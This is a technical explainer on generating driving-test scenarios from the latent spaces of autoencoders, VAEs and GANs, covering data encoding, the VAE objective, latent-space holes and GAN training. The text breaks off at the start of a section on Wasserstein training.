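# Latent-space scenario generation with autoencoders and GANs for testing automated driving

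## Why driving tests use generated scenarios, and what a latent space is

Scenario-based testing checks automated vehicles by putting them through chosen driving situations, mostly in simulation, instead of waiting for those situations to occur on the road. A scenario describes how road users move and interact over time on a given stretch of road, and the vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle. Engineers can write scenarios by hand or copy them from recordings. They can also train a neural network to compress recorded driving into short lists of numbers, then draw new lists and have the network turn them into driving scenarios. The space of all such lists is called the latent space.

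### The mileage argument

The simplest way to test the safety of automated cars is to drive them a great deal and count what goes wrong. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving this would take. US traffic in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles (about 443 million km) without a death. Over a much shorter distance, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers could easily avoid a death by luck, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles.

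That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. If the fleet instead had fatal crashes at a rate 20% below the human rate, demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars.

More common events require much less driving. For reported crashes, the failure-free distance is only 1.6 million miles, which real fleets passed long ago. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's robotaxis had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Small samples were still a problem in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little and its crash rate came out 4% higher than human drivers'.

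Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, put Waymo's total at 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, so a company can cover the kind of distance that looked hopeless for a test fleet. But Waymo accumulated those miles by running a taxi service, too late to inform the decision to deploy it. Confirming each later improvement takes many millions more miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers also need other evidence, named simulation and scenario testing as candidates, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

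### What a scenario contains

*1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) uses a six-layer model to describe a full scenario: the road, the traffic infrastructure, temporary changes such as construction sites, objects such as cars and animals, weather and light, and digital information such as the available communication networks. Many generation methods cover only the objects.

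Descriptions also differ in how specific they are. "A car cuts in from the left" is a functional scenario. Adding ranges, such as a speed between 25 and 35 meters per second, makes it a logical scenario. Choosing one value from every range makes it a concrete scenario, which a simulator needs. EU rules in force since August 2022 require assessments of automated driving systems to use a minimum set of scenarios wherever these fit the system's intended operating conditions. Developers mostly have to find any further scenarios themselves.

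Take a cut-in on a highway, where another vehicle moves from the next lane into the ego lane and the ego vehicle suddenly has less room. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, work with about 44,600 highway maneuvers from 1,735 hours of recordings in Germany. Besides cut-ins, the set includes cut-outs, where a vehicle leaves the ego lane, and cut-throughs, where it crosses the lane in one continuous movement. Each maneuver is a table with 100 rows and 3 columns. A row is one moment, and the columns hold the time, the other vehicle's lateral position relative to the center of the ego lane, and its speed. A few rows of a cut-in might look like this (with invented numbers):

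| Row | Time (s) | Lateral position (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 31.0 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 31.2 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 31.6 |
| 70 | 6.9 | 0.2 | 31.9 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 32.0 |

These 300 numbers describe only part of one layer. The table has no columns for the distance between the two vehicles, the ego vehicle's motion, the road, or the weather. Whoever runs the test has to add these, and they can greatly affect how dangerous the scenario is. For example, a lane change that is harmless 80 meters ahead is an emergency at 8 meters.

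Such recordings contain about 26 ordinary maneuvers an hour, but dangerous ones are rare. At 100 km/h, 1,735 hours of driving covers about 174,000 km, while the US figures in *Driving to Safety* put reported crashes at roughly one per 850,000 km. The comparison is rough because German highways differ from average American roads, but a dataset of this size most likely contains no crash involving the recording car. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses Liu and Feng's term for this problem, the "curse of rarity".

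### Three sources of test cases

Replaying a recorded cut-in in a simulator has the great advantage that someone really drove it. There is no question whether a car can move like that, or whether people do. But a library of replays holds only what the recording cars happened to meet, and dangerous cut-ins are just what it lacks. Accident records help a little. They contain nothing but critical cases, though often not many of them: Cao and colleagues, whom Schütt and colleagues cite, drew their typical pre-crash scenarios between two-wheelers and cars from a catalog of 216 accidents. Replay has a further weakness, which is that the recorded car does not react. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the recording car did, the other driver carries on as if nothing had changed. (A generated table has the same weakness if a simulator simply plays it back row by row.)

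An engineer can instead specify the general shape of a cut-in and vary the details. Mammen and colleagues describe a typical model of this sort. Its nine free parameters are the starting and final lateral positions, the starting speed, and an acceleration and a duration for each of three phases (before, during and after the lane change). The lateral path follows an S-curve, and the speed changes at a constant rate within each phase. Each parameter has a clear physical meaning, and a tester can set a more violent lane change than any on record.

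Real cut-ins do not quite have this shape. For the recorded ones, the S-curve accounts for 83 to 85% of the variation in lateral position, but the straight segments account for only 11 to 18% of the variation in speed. The typical speed error is only about 1 meter per second, but the model misses how gradually drivers speed up and slow down. Mammen and colleagues use the model to measure maneuvers, not to generate them, but a generator built on it would have the same errors. Using five values for each of nine parameters would also give almost two million cut-ins, many of which no driver would ever produce, because the model does not tie the speed to the sharpness of the lane change.

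A learned model learns both the shapes and the combinations from data. After training on thousands of recorded cut-ins, it can produce as many new ones as a tester wants, and nobody has to decide beforehand which parameters a cut-in has. But nobody can tell from the network's weights why a particular cut-in came out as it did, or guarantee that the next one will be possible to drive. A model that imitates its recordings faithfully will also produce dangerous cut-ins about as rarely as they occur in those recordings, so a tester who wants them has to search the latent space for them or push the generator toward them.

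### Autoencoders, VAEs and GANs

Researchers have tried many kinds of model for this job. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, and language models and diffusion models (which turn random noise into data step by step) were prominent in them. Latent-space methods mostly start from simpler models.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses the 300-number cut-in table into a much shorter list called the latent vector, which has ten numbers in the model of Mammen and colleagues. The decoder rebuilds the table from those ten numbers. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt tables are close to the originals. In a plain autoencoder, nobody specifies what the ten numbers represent. The compression works because the 300 numbers are strongly related. A car's position at one moment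 nearly determines its position a tenth of a second later, so a few facts about a cut-in determine most of the rest.

Every cut-in is then a point in a space with ten dimensions. Similar maneuvers tend to sit close together there, and they can form much cleaner groups than in the raw data. In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), clusters of collisions in one-way traffic had a purity of 0.99 in the latent space, against 0.58 for the raw features. A purity of 1 means that each cluster holds a single type. Moving along a straight line in the latent space can also control how critical the decoded scenario is, as in *Critical Scenario Generation for Developing Trustworthy Autonomy* (2023).

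A plain autoencoder has no rule for picking new latent vectors. The vectors it learns may lie in scattered clumps, and the decoder isn't trained on the empty regions between them, so a point from there can decode to a car that jumps sideways. A variational autoencoder (VAE) addresses this by having its encoder output a small cloud of possible latent vectors for each cut-in instead of one point. An extra penalty in training pulls the clouds toward a known distribution, usually a bell curve around zero in each dimension, so they overlap and fill most of the gaps. To generate a new cut-in, the tester draws ten numbers from the bell curves and decodes them.

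A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no encoder. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into a cut-in table, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell generated tables from recorded ones. The two are trained against each other until, ideally, the discriminator does little better than guess. The generator's random input serves as a latent vector, but the basic design offers no direct way to find the vector for a particular recorded cut-in. GANs can also suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator makes only a few kinds of cut-in that reliably pass as recorded. This matters for testing because the other kinds are never generated. The two designs can be combined by using an autoencoder to compress the tables and a GAN to produce new latent vectors for the autoencoder's decoder.

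### Plausibility and coverage

Generated cut-ins are useful as tests only if they are physically plausible, meaning a real car could drive them, and if together they represent the variety of cut-ins that occurs on the road. Plausibility can be checked one trajectory at a time, but coverage is a property of the whole set. A generator that returned the same gentle lane change ten thousand times would pass every physics check, yet it would test the ego vehicle's planner, the software that chooses its motion, in only one situation. Impossible cut-ins can lead engineers to fix behavior that no real car would provoke, while gaps in coverage leave the planner untested in the missing situations without anyone noticing.

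Mammen and colleagues report a generator that matched real driving tolerably well overall but did very badly when its trajectories were checked individually. On another highway dataset, ExiD, they scored four generators on how closely the speeds, accelerations, jerks (rates of change of acceleration) and lateral displacements in their output matched those of real driving overall. A small GAN came second with 7.7, where lower is better, far behind a VAE at 2.9 but ahead of a transformer at 9.2 and a recurrent network at 9.5. When they checked the same trajectories one by one against limits on friction, acceleration and jerk, the share of the GAN's trajectories within the limits was 85.6 percentage points lower than the share of recorded ones.

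On the German recordings, only 12 to 13% of the GAN's cut-ins passed, compared with 85 to 96% of the real ones. The most common reason for failure was abrupt sideways movement. Mammen and colleagues deliberately kept the GAN simple, so these results do not show that GANs in general perform poorly. A match between overall distributions is only a rough proxy for coverage.

On ExiD, by contrast, the VAE's trajectories stayed within the limits more often than the recorded ones did, by 10.9 percentage points. The VAE may have smoothed out the abrupt lane changes that real drivers make, which are some of the driving testers most want to see. Some of the violations in the recordings may also be measurement noise that the VAE removed. The pass rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

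## How recorded driving is encoded as latent vectors

The German cut-in table of 100 rows and 3 columns comes from a few seconds of a log that runs for hours. Getting from that log to the ten latent numbers requires choosing where to cut, how many rows to keep, which quantities to store, and what kind of network compresses the table. Most of these choices discard information that the decoder can't restore.

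### Preparing the data

The test cars that made the German recordings measured the surrounding traffic 50 times a second. Mammen and colleagues find the maneuvers in two passes. Simple rules based on distance along the road first pick out candidates. A time-series forest, which is a classifier built from many decision trees, then uses each candidate's sideways movement to label it as a cut-in, cut-out or cut-through, to the left or to the right. They also remove gaps in the signal, smooth it, and correct for bends. Without that correction, a car keeping its lane around a curve would seem, from behind, to drift sideways much like a car changing lanes.

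Every maneuver must have the same number of rows to fit the network's input. At 50 measurements a second, 100 raw rows would cover only two seconds, less than most lane changes take, so the rows must be spaced further apart in time than the measurements. Keeping time as a column preserves each maneuver's duration.

*A New Multi-vehicle Trajectory Generator to Simulate Vehicle-to-Vehicle Encounters* (Ding, Wang and Zhao, 2018) takes encounters between two cars, recorded by GPS ten times a second, and stretches or shrinks each one to 50 points. A five-second encounter and a twenty-second one then have the same form, and the spacing between neighboring points is the only clue to speed. Anyone replaying a generated encounter has to choose how long it lasts.

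Another option is a window of fixed duration. *Multi-Agent Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with a Transformer-enhanced Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Li, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) uses rounD, a dataset of traffic at German roundabouts filmed by drone at 25 frames a second. Each scenario covers a pair of vehicles over 700 frames, or 28 seconds. Li and colleagues dropped trajectories shorter than 250 frames, and pairs that overlapped for fewer than 100 frames because these have little interaction to learn from. Keeping every third frame left 234 rows, 0.12 seconds apart. Networks can also take sequences of varying length, but Li and colleagues avoided this because it makes training much more complex.

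| Model | Recording | Rows | Columns | Latent numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammen and colleagues | Car sensors, 50 per second | 100 | Time, lateral position, speed | 10 |
| Ding and colleagues | GPS, 10 per second | 50 | Two coordinates for each of two cars | 10 |
| Li and colleagues | Drone video, 25 per second | 234 | Two coordinates for each of two vehicles | 20 |

The choice of columns determines how small errors affect a decoded scenario. If the columns contain only positions, speed and acceleration must be calculated from the differences between neighboring rows, which magnifies errors. If the rows are 0.12 seconds apart and one position is 10 cm off, the calculated speed changes by about 0.8 m/s and the acceleration by about 14 m/s², which is more than a car reaches in an emergency stop. Li and colleagues say that relying on positions limits how smooth their speed profiles can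 be.

A model can instead store the driver's inputs. *Imitative Planning using Conditional Normalizing Flow* (Agarwal, Gulino and colleagues, 2020) encoded two seconds of acceleration and steering angle, with five values of each per second. Adding up the effects of these inputs gives smooth positions, but errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² in acceleration puts the car 0.2 meters off after two seconds and 39 meters off after 28. The German table is a compromise that stores position across the road and speed along it.

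Columns also need comparable scales. The training error sums squared differences, so training mostly reduces the error in whichever column varies most. In the German data that column is speed, according to Mammen and colleagues. Ding and colleagues scaled all their coordinates to between −1 and 1.

Some data must be held back to check the model, and the way the data is split can make the results look better than they should. Mammen and colleagues first split their data by maneuver, so cut-ins from one recording could appear in both the training data and the held-back data. When they split by whole recordings instead, the model still separated the six maneuver types with an error of about 1%, which they take as a sign of robustness. Reconstruction was less stable. Its error rose from 0.021 to 0.180 for cut-outs to the left and from 0.064 to 0.263 for cut-outs to the right, though it fell for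 two of the six types. Maneuvers from one recording probably resemble each other, so splitting by maneuver is an easier test.

### What different encoders capture

Mammen and colleagues use a convolutional encoder. A convolutional layer slides a short window down the rows and computes the same weighted sums at every position, so a sum can respond to the start of a sideways movement wherever it occurs in the table. Three such layers turn the 3 columns into 25, then 50, then 100, while the number of rows stays at 100, so the data grow from 300 numbers to 10,000. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then compress the data. The decoder roughly reverses these steps.

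Convolution suits a single car and a short maneuver, where most of the information is in the local shape of the curves. *Evaluation of AI methods for scenario variation*, a master's thesis from 2024, compared VAEs, GANs and hybrids of the two on cut-ins, cut-outs and cut-throughs. A convolutional VAE gave the best results for the computation it needed, but this is weak evidence for convolution itself because the thesis compared kinds of generator.

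A recurrent encoder reads the table one row at a time and updates a running summary, called the hidden state. It takes order into account and accepts sequences of any length, but it tends to lose information from early rows as later ones overwrite the summary. Ding and colleagues ran a recurrent network over each encounter both forwards and backwards because, they argued, a reversed trajectory is still reasonable. Their model produced smoother paths than a forward-only VAE, whose paths contained circles and sharp turns. They also changed the decoder, so the encoder may not explain the improvement.

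Transformers use attention, which compares every row directly with every other row and weighs them by relevance. A transformer encoder can therefore relate a car's braking at the entry of a roundabout to its position fifteen seconds later without passing the information through all the rows between. The computation grows with the square of the number of rows. Attention can also relate vehicles to each other and to the map. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) alternates attention over time, over other vehicles and over lanes, and limits it to the nearest vehicles and lane segments to save computation. It encodes positions relative to each other, so the same encounter is treated the same way regardless of its location or the road's direction.

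A graph network represents each vehicle as a node and passes messages between nodes, so it can easily handle scenes with different numbers of vehicles. The traffic simulator in *TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021) combines a recurrent network for each vehicle's past motion, a convolutional network for an image of the map, and a graph network for the interactions between vehicles. Li and colleagues use a convolutional layer, then a recurrent layer, then transformer layers. They did not train a version without the transformer layers, so we can't tell from their results how much these add.

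The map must also be encoded. *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compares the usual formats. An image of the road takes little computation to process, but the pixels for a lane's left and right edges can have the same label. Lines and polygons keep the exact geometry but take more memory and computation. Graphs represent how lanes and vehicles relate but become hard to manage in large datasets.

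### The training objective

A VAE's encoder gives each cut-in a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent dimension. These define the cut-in's posterior, which *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes as a distribution of plausible latent values. Training pulls the posteriors toward a bell curve called the prior, which usually has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension.

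Each training step draws a point from the posterior, decodes it, and compares the result with the original table. The loss to minimize has two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original and decoded tables. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Against the standard prior, each latent dimension contributes

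KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

Suppose the encoder gives a cut-in a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in some dimension. Then σ² is 0.25 and −ln σ² is 1.386, so the KL term is ½ (1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1) = 0.82. Of this, 0.5 comes from the shifted mean and 0.32 from the narrower spread. A distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would make the term zero, but it would be the same for every cut-in and give the decoder no information. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 while keeping the mean at 1 raises the term to about 3.0. The KL term in effect penalizes the encoder for specifying a particular cut-in more precisely.

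Random draws cause a problem for training. The training algorithm needs to know how a small change in μ or σ would change the loss, and a number that comes out of a random draw gives no such answer. The reparameterization trick moves the randomness elsewhere. The computer draws ε from the standard bell curve and computes

z = μ + σε

With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and a draw of ε = −0.6, the latent value z is 0.7. With ε fixed, raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 lowers z by 0.006. The algorithm can trace these changes through the decoder to the loss and adjust the encoder accordingly.

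### Large and small beta

The weight β controls the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and an orderly latent space. When β is large, the distributions that the encoder assigns to recorded cut-ins widen and overlap more. This leaves fewer gaps in the latent space but makes reconstructions worse, because the decoder has to produce one output that suits several overlapping cut-ins. At the extreme, the encoder returns the prior for every input along a dimension, a problem known as posterior collapse.

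Ding and colleagues found this in their simpler VAE. They varied one latent number at a time, decoded the result and encoded it again. Two of the ten numbers came back as pure noise whatever value they were given, so they carried no information about the encounter.

With a small β, the clouds shrink to near-points that the encoder can put wherever reconstruction is easiest, and the model behaves much like a plain autoencoder. Mammen and colleagues set β to 0.0001, while Li and colleagues raise it from 0.4 to 0.8 during training. The KL of 0.82 from the example would add 0.00008 to the loss in Mammen and colleagues' model and 0.65 in Li and colleagues' model at the end of training. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a reconstruction error averaged over 300 numbers is 300 times smaller than the same error summed, and the right β changes with it. Still, Mammen and colleagues'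 KL penalty is tiny next to the validation errors they report, which are between 0.02 and 0.12. When they tried a stronger penalty, physical quantities such as speed became harder to read off single latent dimensions, which they interpret as a loss of useful information.

Some methods avoid fixing β at a single hand-picked value. Li and colleagues increase β gradually, so that the model learns to reconstruct before β strongly constrains the latent space. Agarwal and colleagues adjust the balance between reconstruction and this constraint during training, with a formula that gives reconstruction error more weight as that error shrinks.

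### Conditional VAEs and prediction

A cut-in generator that samples from a fixed prior receives no information about the situation in which the cut-in will happen. A conditional VAE can take in this context in two different ways.

Li and colleagues give the encoder and decoder a label for the route each vehicle takes through the roundabout. The prior is the same standard normal distribution for every label. A tester picks a label and draws a latent vector, and the decoder generates a complete 28-second scenario of that type.

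TrafficSim and the model of Gong and colleagues also make the prior depend on the context. The prior network receives the map and the vehicles' past motion and outputs a probability distribution over latent vectors. The posterior network does the same but also receives the vehicles' future motion. During training, the KL term pulls the two distributions together, and the decoder learns to rebuild the recorded future from posterior samples. At test time there is no recorded future, so the model samples from the prior instead. Each sample decodes to one possible continuation, and many samples give a forecast and an estimate of its uncertainty.

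Suppose a car in the next lane is closing fast on a slow truck. A well-trained prior network would put much of its probability on latent vectors that the decoder turns into a lane change. If the prior in some dimension has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, and the posterior for the recorded maneuver has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the KL divergence is only about 0.09, compared with 0.82 against the standard prior. Most of the maneuver is already predictable from the context, so the latent vector has to encode only what the context leaves open, such as the driver's intentions.

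Like other models that imitate recordings, a conditional VAE rarely generates dangerous continuations of a scene. Gong and colleagues believe that these continuations occupy their own regions of the latent space, where samples from the ordinary prior seldom fall.

### One latent vector per scene or per vehicle

When a scene has several road users, the designer must choose between one latent vector for the whole scene and a separate vector for each vehicle. Ding and colleagues chose a single vector for their generator, MTG, which compresses an encounter between two cars into ten numbers and decodes it with two recurrent branches, one for each car. At every step, each branch receives the other's previous hidden state, so each car's path depends on the other's. Changing one of the ten numbers can move the point where the cars meet or rotate their directions of travel.

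The ten latent numbers describe the interaction directly, but the number of vehicles is fixed, so adding a third car would require another branch and new training. MTG also has no information about the road. Ding and colleagues judged the results mostly by inspecting plots. When they encoded generated encounters again, the new latent numbers varied far more than the ones used to generate the encounters, so the encoder did not reliably recover the latent numbers from the decoder's output.

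Suo and colleagues split the scene's latent vector into one part per vehicle. One graph network computes the parts and another decodes them, and both pass messages between vehicles. The messages are essential because two cars decoded separately could both take the same gap. The decoder is deterministic, so the latent vector must represent all the uncertainty about the future. This design works for any number of vehicles.

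TrafficSim also redraws its latent vectors as the simulation runs. It plans several seconds ahead, moves every vehicle forward by half a second, and then draws again from a prior based on the new situation. A 12-second simulation therefore uses 24 draws, so unlike a German cut-in, the finished scenario does not correspond to one point in the latent space. Redrawing lets other vehicles react if the ego vehicle does something unexpected.

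In tests on city driving, 0.5% of vehicles in TrafficSim's scenarios collided, compared with 2.9% for an earlier forecasting model with the same kind of latent variable. After eight seconds, vehicles in the best of 15 samples were on average 1.13 meters from their real positions. Most of the reduction in collisions came from training over whole simulated sequences, not from the latent space. A version of TrafficSim without this training had 2.3% of vehicles in collisions. Adding it lowered the rate to 0.6%, and an explicit penalty for collisions lowered it to 0.5%.

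Later models, including that of Gong and colleagues, have kept one latent vector per vehicle. *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (Lu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives each vehicle two latent variables, a continuous one for driving style and one with a few possible values for intention, such as turning left or going straight. A short list of values suits intention better than a normal distribution because there is no sensible maneuver halfway between a left turn and a right turn.

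### A two-vehicle model for roundabouts

Li and colleagues' model, for example, covers pairs of vehicles at a four-armed roundabout in Aachen. They exclude cars that leave where they entered or go around more than once, so each vehicle has 12 possible combinations of entry and exit. A pair of vehicles then has 78 combinations, ignoring which vehicle comes first. Li and colleagues kept only those with at least 300 recorded examples, which left 28 categories and 30,329 scenarios. A tester therefore can't use the model to generate scenarios from the 50 rarer categories on request.

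The encoder compresses the 936 numbers in the 234 rows and 4 columns into 20 latent dimensions. Training ran for 400 passes through the data, and β rose steadily from 0.4 to 0.8 over the first 200. Li and colleagues used 70% of the scenarios for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

Reconstructed positions had root mean squared errors of 2.3 meters along one axis and 1.8 meters along the other over the 28 seconds, which Li and colleagues call reasonable for such long and complex scenarios. The combined error is about 3 meters, nearly the width of a lane. That is small for reproducing the shape of a path but large for reproducing a near miss. The test may also have been too easy. The whole dataset has about 12,700 road users at three roundabouts, so the average vehicle must appear in several of the 30,329 pairs, and a random split by scenario puts many of the same vehicles in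 both the training and test sets.

To check the interactions, Li and colleagues compared 500 recorded and 500 generated scenarios from one category, in which the paths of the two vehicles always cross. One measure was the lowest time to collision in each scenario, where time to collision is the time until the vehicles would hit each other if both kept their speed and direction. The other was post-encroachment time, the gap between one vehicle leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it. In the recordings this gap mostly ranged from 1.5 to 16 seconds. The generated scenarios had a similar distribution but more cases below 1.5 seconds.

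The extra close calls may be the most valuable output for a tester, if the model combined ordinary entry times into rarer and tighter encounters, as a generator should. But they may also be an artifact of position errors. A vehicle at 8 m/s covers 3 meters in under 0.4 seconds, so errors of the size found in reconstruction could turn a comfortable gap into a close one. Comparing the distributions can't show which explanation is correct. Time to collision is also an awkward measure in a roundabout, where no vehicle keeps its direction for long.

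Li and colleagues then varied one latent dimension at a time from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5, held the other 19 at zero, and decoded each point. Five dimensions clearly affected how the vehicles interacted. Varying the first took vehicle 1 from approaching at a steady speed to braking before the entry and accelerating after it, while its path stayed nearly the same. Varying the twentieth delayed vehicle 2's entry but left its speed profile much the same. Testers can adjust these dimensions to create tighter encounters.

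The sweep went only 3 units from the center of the latent space, however. Random draws from a 20-dimensional bell curve typically lie about 4.5 units from the center, and about 98% of them lie more than 3 units away, so the effects may look different at the points a generator uses. Li and colleagues also note that the model does worse in categories with few examples and has no data on vehicle size or road boundaries.

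### Where the prior and the encoded data differ

Every VAE described here relies on draws from the prior resembling the latent vectors of real recordings, but training doesn't guarantee this. The KL term pulls each recording's cloud toward the prior separately, while the quality of new samples depends on how well the average of all the clouds in the training set, called the aggregate posterior, matches the prior. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the established name "hole problem" for a mismatch between the two.

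A hole can form in the latent space even when the encoded data match the prior's mean and standard deviation. Suppose half the cut-ins are gentle and half are sharp, and one latent dimension separates them. The encoder puts the gentle ones in a cloud around −0.95 and the sharp ones around 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Together they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, like the prior. But about 24% of draws from the prior fall between −0.3 and 0.3, where only 1.5% of the encoded data lie, so the decoder has had almost no training on those points. The KL term for each cut-in is only 1.2, which adds about 0.00012 to the loss when β is 0.0001. Training will therefore keep the separation if it helps reconstruction at all.

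The German model has signs of this. In three of its nine ordinary latent dimensions, Mammen and colleagues found several separate peaks instead of one bell curve, and one of the three closely follows the distribution of speeds in the recordings. (The tenth dimension has peaks by design, one for each maneuver type.)

*Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) searched VAEs trained on images for holes, meaning latent vectors that are likely under the prior but unlikely under the aggregate posterior. These vectors decoded to visibly bad images, such as digits with thickened lines. They were scattered throughout the latent space, so staying close to the center would not have avoided them. On two of the three datasets, the model also assigned higher probability to the bad images than to real ones. If driving models behave the same way, a tester can't filter out faulty cut-ins by their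 likelihood under the VAE.

Longer training does not necessarily fix posterior collapse or this mismatch. *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) reports that both can occur even when the VAE's loss is at its minimum. *D2C* (2021) adds that holes can remain when the measured distance between the two distributions is fairly low, because a small region can be badly covered without changing that distance much.

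One remedy is to draw from a distribution fitted to encoded data instead of from the plain prior. *Evaluation of Different Generative Models* (2025), which compared VAEs and GANs on more than 8,000 recorded cut-ins, did this for a convolutional VAE with ten latent dimensions. The study fitted mixtures of bell curves to the means and variances that the encoder produced for real cut-ins. To make a new cut-in, it drew a mean and a variance from these mixtures, added noise in the usual way, and decoded the result. This VAE gave better cut-ins than three kinds of GAN. But the mixtures describe each latent number separately, so a new vector can combine a value typical of slow traffic with one that occurs only at high speed. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) instead keeps drawing from a simple distribution and trains a filter that rejects points where encoded data are scarce.

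The problem is most severe in a plain autoencoder. Its loss contains only the reconstruction error, with no term for where the latent vectors lie. If the encoder multiplied every vector by 1,000 and the decoder divided by 1,000 before decoding, the reconstructions would be identical. Without a prior, the model has no distribution from which to draw a latent vector for a new cut-in.

A deterministic autoencoder doesn't learn a distribution to sample from, so one has to be added after training. *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* (2019) proposes encoding all the training data and fitting a distribution to the resulting points. A distribution concentrated exactly on those points would return only the recorded cut-ins, while a very smooth one would also cover the empty regions between them, so the fit has to balance the two.

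## GANs that generate trajectories or latent vectors

A plain autoencoder can generate new cut-ins if a distribution is fitted to the latent vectors of encoded recordings and then sampled. A generative adversarial network (GAN) can replace the fitted distribution. Its generator learns to output latent vectors that resemble the encoded ones, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them into cut-ins. A GAN can also output the cut-in table directly, without an autoencoder. Both designs use the same training method.

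### The GAN objective

*Evaluation of Different Generative Models* (Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle, 2025), the comparison on more than 8,000 recorded cut-ins, uses a GAN that outputs whole tables. Its generator turns ten random numbers from a standard normal distribution into a table of 100 rows and 3 columns. The discriminator receives a recorded or generated table and estimates the probability that the table is a recording. The generator never receives a recorded cut-in, so it learns about real driving only through the discriminator. The training algorithm calculates how the discriminator's output would change if each of the 300 generated numbers changed a little, and adjusts the generator's weights to raise that output.

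Håkansson and Wall (2021), in *Driving Scenario Generation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, a master's thesis with the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact, give the objective that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014:

min over G, max over D:  E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a recorded cut-in, z is the random input, G(z) is the generated cut-in, D is the discriminator's output and E is the average. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for recorded cut-ins and 0.2 for generated ones, the value is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. If it can't distinguish them and outputs 0.5 for everything, the value is 2 ln 0.5 = −1.39. Training the discriminator raises the value toward zero, while training the generator lowers it. The algorithm alternates between the two, usually on small batches (32 cut-ins in the 2025 comparison).

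For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

so a kind of cut-in that is three times as common in the recordings as in the generated set gets 0.75. With this discriminator in place, the objective equals 2 JS − 2 ln 2, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is a measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical and ln 2 when they don't overlap at all.

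Early in training, the discriminator usually spots the generator's output easily, and the generator learns little from it. If D is 0.01 for a generated cut-in, the slope of ln(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score (the number it converts into a probability) has a magnitude of only 0.01. The usual remedy, which Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle also use, is to train the generator to minimize −ln D(G(z)) instead. The slope of this loss has a magnitude of 0.99 at the same point, so bad cut-ins give the strongest signal.

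### Unstable training and mode collapse

Most neural networks are trained to reduce a single loss. A GAN trains two networks with opposing objectives, so a step that improves one changes the problem for the other. This can make training unstable, as in a simple game where one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both players repeatedly take small steps in their own best direction at the same time, they circle the solution and drift outward. With a step size of 0.1, they are 64% further from it after 100 steps than at the start. GANs can oscillate in a similar way, and their losses are a poor guide to progress because each loss depends on the current strength of the other network.

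Mode collapse happens because the generator's loss rates each generated cut-in separately and does not reward variety. Suppose the discriminator currently scores gentle cut-ins 0.7 and sharp ones 0.4. A generator that makes half of each has an average loss of 0.64, while one that makes only gentle cut-ins has a loss of 0.36, so training moves the generator toward gentle ones. The discriminator then lowers their score because they are now more common in the generated data than in the recordings. Ideally, this brings the sharp ones back, but the generator may instead jump to another narrow group and repeat the cycle.

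The missing kinds of cut-in are hard to notice because each generated cut-in may look fine. The basic GAN in the 2025 comparison closely matched the recorded distribution of lateral positions but missed key peaks in the distribution of speeds. Some speed ranges common on the road were therefore too rare among its cut-ins, and any failure rate calculated from them would be inaccurate.

### Wasserstein training with a gradient penalty

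The Jensen–Shannon divergence also doesn't measure how far apart two distributions are when they don't overlap. Suppose that every recorded cut-in ends exactly at the center of the ego lane and every generated one ends 3.5 meters to the side. The divergence is ln 2, and it is still ln 2 if the generator improves until its cut-ins end 0.1 meters to the side. A generator trained against a perfect discriminator would therefore get no signal that it had improved.

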